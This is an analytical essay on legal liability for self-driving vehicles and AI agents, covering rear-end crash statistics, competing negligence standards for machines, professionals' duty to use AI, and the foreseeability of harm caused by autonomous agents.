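| All crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Hit from behind | 30 | 25 |
| Other crashes | 70 | 15 |
| Share hit from behind | 30% | 62.5% |

Other drivers run into the machines less often than they run into human drivers, 25 times instead of 30. These crashes still make up double the share for machines that they do for humans, because the other crashes fell from 70 to 15. A reader who saw only the bottom row might mistakenly conclude that machines brake dangerously.

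### Rear-end crashes per mile

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and a fair comparison requires crashes of similar severity. Companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which automation was driving on a public road. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of the crashes to the police.

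Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, excluding freeways. The rear-end figures below cover two-vehicle crashes.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
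| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

The two human rear-end figures match because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of its 64 crashes, or 20%, compared with about 11% for human drivers. The real data therefore show the same pattern as the invented example, in which the share of crashes that are hits from behind rises while their rate falls. Here the share nearly doubles. The fall in the rate is less certain than the rise in the share, because 13 crashes is a small number and the interval barely includes no difference.

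According to a repost of an article from The Verge, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told a Senate committee that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the IIHS count, in which front-to-rear crashes were 36% of the 736 across all companies. Even if the figure is right, a share of crashes cannot show that other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other.

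Waymo has since published results for 220.6 million driverless miles, up to March 2026. It counts 73 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 139 that human drivers would have had. Injury crashes of all types were 82% lower, so front-to-rear crashes made up about 47% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 16% for human drivers.

Those totals combine crashes in which the Waymo was hit with crashes in which it hit someone, and the difference matters for the presumption. As a rough estimate, the benchmark car would be the one hit in about half of the 139 human crashes, or 70. If Waymo's 73 crashes split 13 to 2, as in the IIHS data, another vehicle hit the Waymo in about 63. Because 63 is close to 70, Waymo's cars may be hit from behind about as often as human drivers, and most of the improvement may come from their running into other vehicles less often. The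 13-to-2 ratio comes from only 15 crashes of a somewhat different kind, so the estimate could easily be off.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes other companies by using a method that doesn't need mileage data. The method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates how much a type of vehicle is on the road from how often it gets hit, then compares that with how often it hits other vehicles. Human drivers score exactly 1 in rear-end crashes. Driverless vehicles scored 0.121, or about one crash as the striking vehicle for every eight as the struck one. Without Waymo, the score was 0.143, though its interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

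A system that brakes abruptly would be hit from behind more often, and this method would make it look better at avoiding the car ahead than it is. Jang raises this problem and looks for signs of it in how the cars were moving. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the self-driving vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias. This check is not very reassuring, because a car hit while still braking counts as moving, so abrupt braking could itself lower the stationary percentage.

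### How many needless stops would matter

Suppose that needless stops explain 5% of rear-end crashes behind human drivers and 25% behind a particular driving system (both numbers are invented). The following driver is still more likely to be at fault in a crash behind the system, by three to one. If a court uses the presumption against that driver only to decide who must produce evidence first, it does little harm. If a court uses it to decide cases without a hearing, it could blame the wrong driver in up to a quarter of crashes behind the system, compared with up to a twentieth behind human drivers. The actual shares would be lower, because some drivers who meet a needless stop are also following too closely. With figures like these, courts could keep the presumption, but they would need evidence of why the car stopped.

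The problem would not show up in a good overall safety record. In the earlier invented example, other vehicles hit human-driven cars from behind 30 times and machines 25 times. With the new percentages, needless stops account for 1.5 of the 30 crashes and about 6 of the 25. The machines are hit from behind less often overall, but their needless stops cause about four times as many crashes.

The percentages also change how much a court should believe a following driver who swears that the car ahead stopped for no reason. Suppose 90% of following drivers swear to this when it is true, and 20% swear to it when it is false, because they missed the real hazard or are lying.

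| Invented figures, per 1,000 rear-end crashes | Behind human drivers | Behind the system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes after a needless stop | 50 | 250 |
| Of these, followers who swear to one | 45 | 225 |
| Other crashes | 950 | 750 |
| Of these, followers who swear to a needless stop | 190 | 150 |
| Chance that a sworn account is right | 19% | 60% |

A driver's sworn account is probably wrong when a human was driving the car ahead, so New York's reluctance to send a case to trial on that account alone makes some sense. The same account from an equally honest group of drivers is probably right when this system was driving the car ahead, and a judge would be mistaken to give it the weight such accounts have always had.

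There is little real evidence on the percentage. In the Phoenix data from Schwall and colleagues, at most one of the fifteen events in which another vehicle hit the Waymo looks like a needless stop. That is 7%, but with so few events the 95% interval runs from under 1% to 32%, which includes both invented figures. The data also come from software that is now seven years old.

Teoh and colleagues provide a closer check, because they recorded both which vehicle struck the other and whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to the crash. Among the 53 front-to-rear crashes that might have been reported to the police, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in three (about 6%) and likely the primary contributor in seven (13%). So in at least four of the 50 or so crashes in which it was not the striking vehicle (8% or more), the coders thought it was, or might have been,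 mainly responsible. Some of those vehicles may have cut in front of someone rather than stopped for no reason, and the coders had only the companies' own descriptions, some of them partly redacted.

A small sample of well-documented crashes would do better. In a sample of 50, a system with a 5% rate of needless stops would produce two or three, and one with a 25% rate would produce twelve or thirteen, which is enough to tell them apart nearly every time. On the rough estimate above, Waymo already has records of more than 50 such injury crashes, but outsiders lack access to the recordings. Until they have it, a fleet's crash statistics can give a judge a reason to order the log for a particular crash, but they are a poor substitute for the log itself.

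### Why insurance claims cannot test the presumption

Claims data seem to avoid some of these difficulties, since insurers investigate crashes and have money at stake. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger of their studies, which covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

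Insurers setting premiums need liability claims figures to estimate what they will have to pay. The same figures are unreliable evidence of who causes rear-end crashes. A liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible, and in a rear-end crash the adjuster usually starts by presuming that the rear driver is at fault, so the figures partly reflect the presumption being checked.

Of the 1,000 invented crashes in which a driver hit the system from behind, 250 followed a needless stop by the system. If adjusters apply the presumption every time, the following drivers' insurers pay for all 1,000 crashes and the system's own insurer pays for none. A lawyer could then cite the system's payout record as proof that the following driver is always at fault in crashes with this system, even though the presumption produced that record. Counting claims filed instead of claims paid would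 help a little, but a driver whose own insurer has told him he will lose may never file a claim.

The same reasoning appears in research unrelated to payouts. Chen and Shladover mention a Waymo report that 55% of its crashes occurred while its car was stationary, "which means the fault was with the other vehicle driver". That is often true, but the other driver may not be solely at fault if the Waymo car had stopped for a shadow two seconds earlier.

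Jang ran into a related problem when using a language model to code the companies' crash descriptions. Jang instructed the model to identify the striking vehicle from the geometry of the contact and to ignore fault. Separate records of where the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Jang attributes this to how the companies worded their descriptions, and used the contact records for the rear-end estimate instead.

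Crash counts at least avoid the problem with payouts. Waymo (2026) compares injury and airbag crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a crash after a needless stop counts against the company like any other. But the counts don't record why the car had stopped.

### Records that would give an answer

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles kept separate. They also want a standard code for crash type, a record of whether software or a person was in control immediately before impact, and a ban on redacting entire crash descriptions. Those changes would make it possible to calculate rear-end crash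 rates for every operator.

Crash and claims records would not identify needless stops. To find those, companies would have to log the cause of every hard stop, including the great majority that end without a crash, before anyone has decided who was to blame. An independent reviewer would then need to check a sample against the raw recordings, and each entry should include the software version. The federal request to Zoox for hard-braking data was a step in that direction. Insurers could help by keeping records of the claims they refuse, with the reason, and noting whether the adjuster saw a braking log or simply applied the usual rule.

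The figure for human drivers would remain a guess for longer. Police reports rarely establish that a driver braked for nothing, so the 5% in the example is no better supported than the 25%. Dashcams and studies that fit volunteers' cars with cameras could supply some of the missing evidence, though the studies tend to cover few places and short periods.

In June 2025 the federal regulator raised the damage threshold for crash reports, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Researchers had good reason to welcome this, since 78% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported. But the change may also have made needless stops harder to find. A car that stops needlessly on a city street is often only bumped by the car behind, and many of those bumps may no longer appear in the federal data.

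## Choosing the standard a machine's conduct is measured against

Even if a braking log shows that a self-driving car stopped for a shadow before a crash, whether stopping was careless depends on what the court compares the car with. A careful human driver would have kept going, but another company's software might have braked too, and the car's own fleet might crash far less often than people do. These comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) called the choice of standard for an algorithm "an open question", and few cases have reached the courts since.

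### What the reasonable person standard takes for granted

The reasonable person differs from the average person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, gives the example of texting while driving, which the average driver may do occasionally but a reasonable driver would not. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) makes a similar point about a spill in a grocery store. A court might want to know how long most stores take to clean one up, but slowness isn't reasonable just because most stores are slow.

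The standard does depend on human limits when courts decide what to forgive. Every driver needs a second or more to react and can look in only one direction at a time, so a driver who hits someone because of these limits usually was not careless. Courts are much less forgiving of limits peculiar to one person. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case that Rane discusses, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire, and the court rejected his excuse that he had used his own best judgment. Driving software has neither kind of limit in the usual form. It can watch every direction at once and respond in half a second, yet fail to recognise something that any child could name.

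Common sense is also part of the standard. Rane points out that most people have a rough, shared idea of reasonable behaviour and can explain it to each other, which may be why so few disputes end in court. Jurors rely on that idea too. In a driving case, most of them have driven and can imagine themselves in the defendant's position, but they have learned little from their own experience about how software perceives a road.

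Shared experience also helps people protect themselves from each other's mistakes. Drivers leave room for another driver who drifts out of lane or brakes late, because they have seen it many times and probably done it themselves. Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and suggests asking whether a person could have understood the mistake, worked around it and limited the damage.

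Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, imagines a self-driving truck that keeps accelerating into a traffic jam because its software has classified the stopped cars as background scenery, a mistake nobody would make allowances for. Suppose the company operating these trucks has one crash per million miles, while human truck drivers have four. Over 100 million miles, its trucks crash 100 times instead of 400. If ten of those 100 crashes are like Dickinson's, the trucks have made the roads much safer, but they have also driven ten times into a line of cars that any careful driver would have seen.

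### A careful human driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver", so that a victim can sue the manufacturer for negligent driving by its software. The court would ask whether a careful person would have driven the truck into the queue. The victim would no longer have to find out what was wrong with the company's testing, which is often the hardest part of a negligence claim against a software company. The manufacturer would keep a human driver's defences, including the argument that the victim was partly to blame. The category also suits the American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers.

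Being safer than people overall may not be a sufficient standard for a machine. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) give some deliberately extreme examples. In one, self-driving vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. In another, total deaths halve, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They think the public would reject both outcomes, and they are probably right.

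They also doubt that anyone can easily calculate a fair average. A national human average includes twelve-year-old cars, snow and drunk drivers, so comparing it with a new robotaxi on dry city streets unfairly favours the robotaxi. Road type alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five in Pennsylvania. A good average can also hide bad driving. If a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking and driving software at the same time, the braking may prevent more crashes than the software causes, and the total will still look like an improvement. A court can avoid these calculations by comparing one manoeuvre with what a careful person would have done.

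*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) objects that a human standard is too lenient for AI, which "can and should outperform humans on many tasks". Suppose a child steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. A careful driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 20 m before braking. At 8 m/s² the car needs another 11 m to stop, so it hits the child at more than 20 mph. Software that reacts in half a second stops the car within 18 m. If a fault delays the software by a further second, the car hits the child at the same speed as the careful driver would. On a strict reading of the human standard, the manufacturer was not careless, even though its car could normally have stopped with 7 m to spare.

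American courts already treat unusual skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances that a reasonable person would take into account, so an amateur's level of care is not always enough for an expert. A court could similarly ask what a careful driver with this car's sensors and reaction time would have done. But jurors would find that question less familiar, and would need engineers to tell them what the car could normally do.

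Safer machines would substantially reduce what a company pays for crashes even if it had to pay for every strange mistake, which weakens the concern that such liability might also lead companies to hold those machines back. Human drivers are in much the same position, since someone with thirty clean years still has to pay, usually through an insurer, for the one red light he runs. If the truck company's crashes are as often careless as other people's and cost as much each, a fleet with a quarter as many crashes per mile pays a quarter as much per mile.

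### Careful and competent driving in Britain

Britain has adopted the careful human driver as a standard in legislation, although for licensing vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows ministers to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". To judge safety, they must consult a statement of principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes careful and competent driving as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers.

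The part of the Act that contains the test was not yet in force in June 2026, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under it until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The government published a draft statement on 17 June. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September and the final statement was due to go before Parliament in 2027.

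The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft, explains that the standard is higher than average driving because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for machines, but companies replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher one. The Law Commissions had suggested a higher standard, that of a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, but the department kept the "careful and competent" standard.

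It also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour. One is that vehicles should act "in a predictable manner", and respondents had mentioned smooth driving without harsh braking as a mark of a careful driver. A car that regularly stopped for shadows would do badly on this principle even if no one had yet hit it.

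The authorisation test determines which vehicles may drive themselves, but not who pays after a crash. The department says the same behaviours could help it judge a collision and choose a sanction. A court hearing a negligence claim might also find them useful because they describe careful driving in terms that apply equally to a person and a machine.

### The machine as the yardstick

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that the law is unfair to machines. A person who injures someone is normally liable only if careless, whereas the supplier of an autonomous machine that causes the same injury is probably strictly liable. Replacing a person with a safer machine can therefore increase a company's legal costs. Abbott would let the supplier defend a negligence claim instead if it first shows that the machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then judge what the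 machine did rather than how it was designed. For the truck in the traffic jam, this test gives much the same result as the computer driver approach, because a reasonable person would have stopped.

Under Abbott's approach, courts would compare people with computers once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place. The driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to the child would be liable because the software would have stopped, even though no one could expect a human to do better. Abbott accepts that people's best efforts would eventually fall short so often that they would be "essentially strictly liable". He would still let them drive at their own peril. In time, courts would hold computers to the standard of other computers.

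His argument is about preventing accidents. He cites figures attributing 94% of American crashes to human error, at a time when more than 37,000 people a year died on the country's roads. If drivers had to pay for every crash that software would have avoided, many would let the software drive.

It seems harsh to call someone careless for failing to do what no human can do. Abbott replies that the law has never excused people for being naturally clumsy, or "hasty and awkward" in Oliver Wendell Holmes's phrase, and that compared with a computer we all are. The comparison is imperfect, because the man with the haystack could have moved it, as any sensible neighbour would have done. A driver cannot choose to react in half a second but can choose whether to drive at all, so Abbott's rule makes sense only if the fault lies in that choice. The rule therefore depends heavily on his condition that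 the machine must be a practical substitute, because a driver who lives in a rural area that no robotaxi serves and cannot afford a self-driving car has no safer choice.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* raises a different difficulty, that in some fields, such as trading on exchanges, holding people to an algorithm's standard might eliminate jobs without the safety benefits Abbott expects on the roads. His conditions exclude fields where machines are no safer, but they do not prevent job losses in the remaining fields, and he leaves those losses to policymakers.

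Comparing machines with machines also works poorly when they share a flaw. If every company's trucks tend to mistake stopped cars for scenery, each company can say that its competitors' trucks would also have driven into the queue. Diamantis adds that many fields have too few algorithms to provide a meaningful baseline. Both problems should shrink as more systems come into use, provided the companies develop them independently.

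### An average of people and machines

Diamantis proposes comparing an AI with everyone who does the same task, human or machine. In the definition that Dickinson quotes, the AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the "weighted average of harm" across all those actors. Diamantis's own summary calls the benchmark a combined incident rate and gives accidents per mile as an example. That means dividing everyone's crashes by everyone's miles, so each driver or system counts in proportion to the distance it covers:

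Average = sum of (share of miles × crashes per million miles)

The table shows this for two invented periods, an early one when people do most of the driving and a later one when they do little.

| Invented figures | Crashes per million miles | Early share of miles | Adds to early average | Later share of miles | Adds to later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 80% | 3.20 | 20% | 0.80 |
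| System A | 1 | 15% | 0.15 | 75% | 0.75 |
| System B | 3.6 | 5% | 0.18 | 5% | 0.18 |
| Everyone | | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 1.73 |

System A passes easily in both periods. System B crashes 10% less often than people do, but it fails in the early period because its crash rate of 3.6 is above the average of 3.53. By the later period its crash rate is more than twice the average, though its software has not changed.

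Diamantis sees this tightening as an advantage, because the legal standard for AI rises as the technology improves. He also points out that the test works from the start, when there may be only one or two systems to compare. He says the test encourages companies to release "all and only" the algorithms that make us safer overall.

This last claim depends on whose driving the system replaces. System B, for example, prevents 0.4 crashes per million miles if its customers would otherwise have driven themselves, but adds 2.6 if they would otherwise have used System A. Measuring B against the average assumes that it replaces a mix of all drivers. A company whose system would have replaced only human drivers may therefore keep it off the road, and people will crash more often as a result.

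The standard is much more lenient for the leading system, System A. A system's own miles pull the combined average towards its own crash rate, so it beats that average exactly when it beats the average of everyone else. In the later period, everyone except System A averages 3.92 crashes per million miles, so System A's rate could rise from 1 to 3.9 and it would still pass. A legislature could prevent this by using the previous year's average. System A would then fail as soon as its rate rose above 1.73.

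The test also lets a small difference in crash rate decide all of a company's liability. At 3.6 crashes per million miles, System B's company pays for every crash the system causes, while at 3.5 it would pay for none. Distinguishing 3.6 from an average of 3.53 with 95% confidence would take about 2.8 billion miles, even if the average itself were known exactly. Waymo's published results to March 2026 covered 220.6 million. A system as good as A would need far fewer miles, so the test works best when the answer is already fairly obvious.

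In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asked whether there would be no liability if a self-driving car met the standard but malfunctioned and killed someone. Diamantis said that if the AI produces fewer accidents than the baseline, "then the answer is yes". On the invented figures for the truck company, nobody injured in the ten queues would recover anything from the company under his rule.

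He argues that a negligence standard should aim to make everyone safer, and that the rule gives companies a reason to release only systems that improve the record. Dickinson, who treats the proposal as one workable option among several, offers a separate answer for the victims. Tort law has never compensated everyone who has an accident, and he thinks private insurance is a more efficient way to cover losses for which nobody was at fault. That answer assumes that driving into a visible line of cars was nobody's fault, which the victims would dispute.

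### One crash or the whole record

Much of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the word "reasonable". A court can ask whether one act was reasonable, such as driving into this queue, or whether a system is reasonable on its record over many millions of miles. The standards give the following results for the truck, whose fleet crashes a quarter as often as human drivers.

| Yardstick | What the court or regulator examines | Result for the truck that hit the queue |
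|---|---|---|
| Careful human driver | The driving before this crash | Careless |
| British authorisation test | What the vehicle is capable of, and later the fleet's yearly performance | No ruling on the victim's claim, though the authorisation may be at risk |
| Reasonable computer | The driving before this crash, compared with other software | Careless, unless other software would have done the same |
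| Combined average | The fleet's crash rate | Not careless |

Under Abbott's proposal, the machine's record determines whether the supplier can defend itself in negligence, and the outcome of the claim then depends on the machine's act. The British scheme also uses both kinds of evidence. A vehicle qualifies for authorisation if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low, but ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction.

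Courts judge people almost entirely by the act, partly because an individual's record is too short to be informative. At a hypothetical human rate of four crashes per million miles, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year has a crash about once every twenty years. A fleet can cover a million miles in a few days, so its record is far more informative. That much driving also makes rare mistakes nearly inevitable. If a particular misreading happens on one trip in a million, a person will probably never make it, but a fleet has about a 63% chance of making it at least once in its first million trips. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* makes the same point about automation in general.

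A regulator deciding whether to allow a system on the road should care a great deal about its safety record, and something like Diamantis's average could help, as long as someone checks which road users bear the remaining risk. The record is much less useful for deciding a claim, because whether the truck's driving wronged the people in the queue doesn't depend on how many other people it spared. The average can also make a company liable for a crash in which its system drove carefully. If System B brakes as well as any careful driver could and still hits the child, its company pays because the system's overall rate is 3.6.

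Judging the machine's specific act is also more practical, because in many crashes the other driver was partly at fault and a jury has to compare that driver's fault with the machine's. A jury can weigh the driver's following too closely against the machine's braking for a shadow, but not sensibly against a rate of 3.6 crashes per million miles.

A court can judge the act without anyone explaining the software. Dickinson discusses *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. His example is the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, which a federal court in California let proceed in 2013 even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug. The inference is strongest for an accident like the truck's, which a careful driver would hardly ever have,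 and weaker for a crash that careful drivers sometimes have.

For a claim about a single crash, the best starting standard is a careful human driver's conduct, adjusted for anything the machine could do that a person could not. This standard gives a clear answer for the truck and for the car that braked for a shadow. It is less helpful where no person does the task in a comparable way, as with a trading program that places thousands of orders a second.

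### Professionals who do without AI

The comparison with machines has begun to matter for human professionals in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement says that a professional may be negligent for failing to use AI. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that a court asks whether a reasonable member of the same profession, with a similar specialism and seniority, ought to have used AI for that task. The answer depends on any guidance from the professional body and on expert evidence about what competent members of the profession do.

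In the drafters' examples, listed by Mills & Reeve, a radiologist might be liable for not using a system that is highly effective at identifying tumours and available at reasonable cost. An auditor might be liable for not using AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions, and a solicitor for not advising a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes that professionals who use AI can also be liable for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its output.

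This rule is milder than Abbott's. The court compares the radiologist with other radiologists, some of whom use the tool, and treats AI as one more piece of equipment. Abbott considered a standard of this kind, based on a reasonable person using an autonomous machine, but argued that a reasonable computer standard would work better. Lavy, Munden and colleagues list him among the experts they consulted for *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The two rules can give different results when a radiologist uses the tool properly but wrongly overrules it. Under the Legal Statement's approach, she is careless only if a competent radiologist would have deferred to the tool. Under Abbott's, she is liable for the mistake once such tools are safer than radiologists and practical to use in their place.

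Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the Taskforce, had been predicting claims of this kind for some time. Vos (2024), in *Damned if you do and damned if you don’t*, a lecture to professional negligence lawyers, gave the example of a doctor who refuses to use an available tool for diagnosing cancer. He also asked how courts would decide that a professional who uses an AI that is, say, 99% accurate takes enough care, but one who uses an AI that is 95% accurate does not. He had no formula, and warned that accuracy can't be measured on a single scale, because a tool that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor might still make worse ones.

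A patient who proves that the radiologist should have used the tool must also prove that using it would have made a difference. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that the usual tests of causation are likely to apply in many of these claims. The tool's overall accuracy may be weak evidence of this difference. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of every 100 tumours and the tool finds 85. The tool might catch only five of the 20 she misses if it mostly finds the same tumours as she does, or all 20 if it is good at finding the ones she finds difficult. The patient needs evidence of how well the tool detects tumours like the one the radiologist missed, and evidence that finding it sooner would have led to a better outcome.

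Some lawyers dislike the idea. A columnist in the Law Gazette, reacting to this part of the Legal Statement, complained that the legal system was rushing to depend on technology made almost entirely in the United States and China, which "one day someone will turn off". The Statement gives professionals some protection against being rushed, because the standard depends heavily on what competent colleagues already do, so a profession that adopts AI slowly will keep its own standard low for a while.

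Courts do not always let a profession decide when its members must adopt a precaution. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which Abbott cites, a patient lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologists had not given her a pressure test for years, because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The Supreme Court of Washington held them liable anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and the disease could cause blindness. A court that reasoned the same way about a cheap, reliable AI tool could find a doctor negligent for not using it, even if most doctors did not use it yet.

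## Deciding what an AI agent's deployer should have foreseen

The ophthalmologists in *Helling* knew about glaucoma, and the dispute was whether they should have tested for it. The deployer of an AI agent may instead argue that nobody could have known about the danger. Negligence law accepts that excuse when it is true, because people cannot take precautions against a danger they have no reason to imagine. Defendants are therefore liable only for harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen.

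Foreseeability rules assume that people can picture how other people and familiar tools go wrong. A hospital manager who employs a clerk to book operating rooms knows that clerks get tired and misread dates, because the manager has done the same. An AI agent might book rooms for a year without making any of a clerk's usual mistakes, then make one that no clerk would make.

### One death and several descriptions

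In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critical heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. The family could reply that the agent made a scheduling error, and that anyone would expect scheduling software to make some errors. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the error was foreseeable.

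American courts usually accept a fairly general description of the harm a defendant should have foreseen. Abungu repeats an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two equally drunk friends drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers. When courts decide whether the harm is too remote from the carelessness, they ask whether it was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. In one New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

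Under Learned Hand's inequality, B < PL, whether a deployer was careless can depend on how generally the harm is described. Suppose a nurse could check the agent's ranking of every urgent patient for $5 each, and would catch nearly every serious error. Without the check, one urgent patient in 100,000 dies because of a wrong ranking of some kind, but the exact chain of events in this case kills only one in 10 million. If a court values a death at $5 million, the expected loss per patient is $50 on the general description and 50 cents on the exact one. Because the check costs $5, leaving it out is careless only on the general description.

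The general description is the right one here because the nurse would have caught the error whatever its cause, so the hospital could choose that precaution without foreseeing the cause. But a description can be too general to help. If the hospital could foresee only that "AI might hurt a patient", the only precaution that follows is not to use AI, and a court that found the hospital careless for using it at all would in effect be imposing strict liability.

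### Abungu's proposals

Foreseeability can come up at three stages of an American negligence claim. A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the harm was too remote. Abungu would change only the judge's question.

States treat that question differently. Oregon's courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide duty, and Abungu would change nothing there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start by presuming a duty but can set it aside for reasons of public policy, which Abungu would allow only in extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so the developer of the hospital's agent might win before a jury heard any evidence, by arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular error. In states like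 New York, Abungu wants judges to treat all personal injuries that result from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of the developer's agent as one foreseeable category of harm.

He argues that developers chose the unpredictability they later plead as a defence. They use very large neural networks because these perform better than simpler models whose workings people can follow, and they leave decisions to the agent because that makes it more useful. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of the results of these choices.

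The proposal itself would largely keep negligence distinct from strict liability, even though "any personal injury" is a broad category. The family would get past the judge but would still have to persuade a jury that the developer was careless in designing, testing or releasing the agent, and that the death was not too remote.

Abungu's reasoning applies more broadly than his proposal. If choosing an unpredictable design is itself the fault, every developer of a modern language model is at fault before anything goes wrong. A jury should accept that argument only where a more predictable design would have done the job. One might have worked in the hospital, where a fixed rule could have stopped the agent from moving any critical patient down the list without a doctor's approval. But nobody has a simple, transparent model that would work as well for an agent that has to converse on any subject.

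The proposals cover personal injury claims against developers in the United States. Someone suing the hospital would seldom need them, because a hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care. Disputes with a deployer are usually about what it should have done, which depends on how specifically a jury describes the danger.

### Autonomous acts in English law

In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, the UK Legal Statement says it is "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on the system's abilities and limits, how autonomous it was, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

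Read alone, the passage seems to impose strict liability with a single defence, and how often that defence succeeds depends on how broadly "kind" is read. Hardly any hospital could use it if the kind of act is "making a scheduling error", but nearly every hospital could if it is the exact sequence inside the software.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the passage in the Statement's discussion of what breaks the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain. An AI agent's decision resembles a human one in some ways, but there may be no other person to hold responsible for it. The Statement therefore concludes that the company will usually remain liable if the agent's autonomous act was of a foreseeable kind.

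A claimant suing in negligence must still prove carelessness. Under the Statement, the victim bears the loss if nobody was at fault and no strict liability rule applies. The strict liability objection therefore fails against the Statement as a whole, although a court that relied only on the one passage could easily err.

According to Freshfields, developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, while careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable. A hospital that used a general-purpose agent to rank heart patients without first testing it on past schedules would have a weak defence against liability.

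### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Proving carelessness can be expensive even when an AI system's behaviour was outrageous. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. The family could probably find evidence that the developer was careless, but only after a long and costly search through the developer's records. Expert witnesses may also be scarce, because many people who understand these systems used to work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access to their models.

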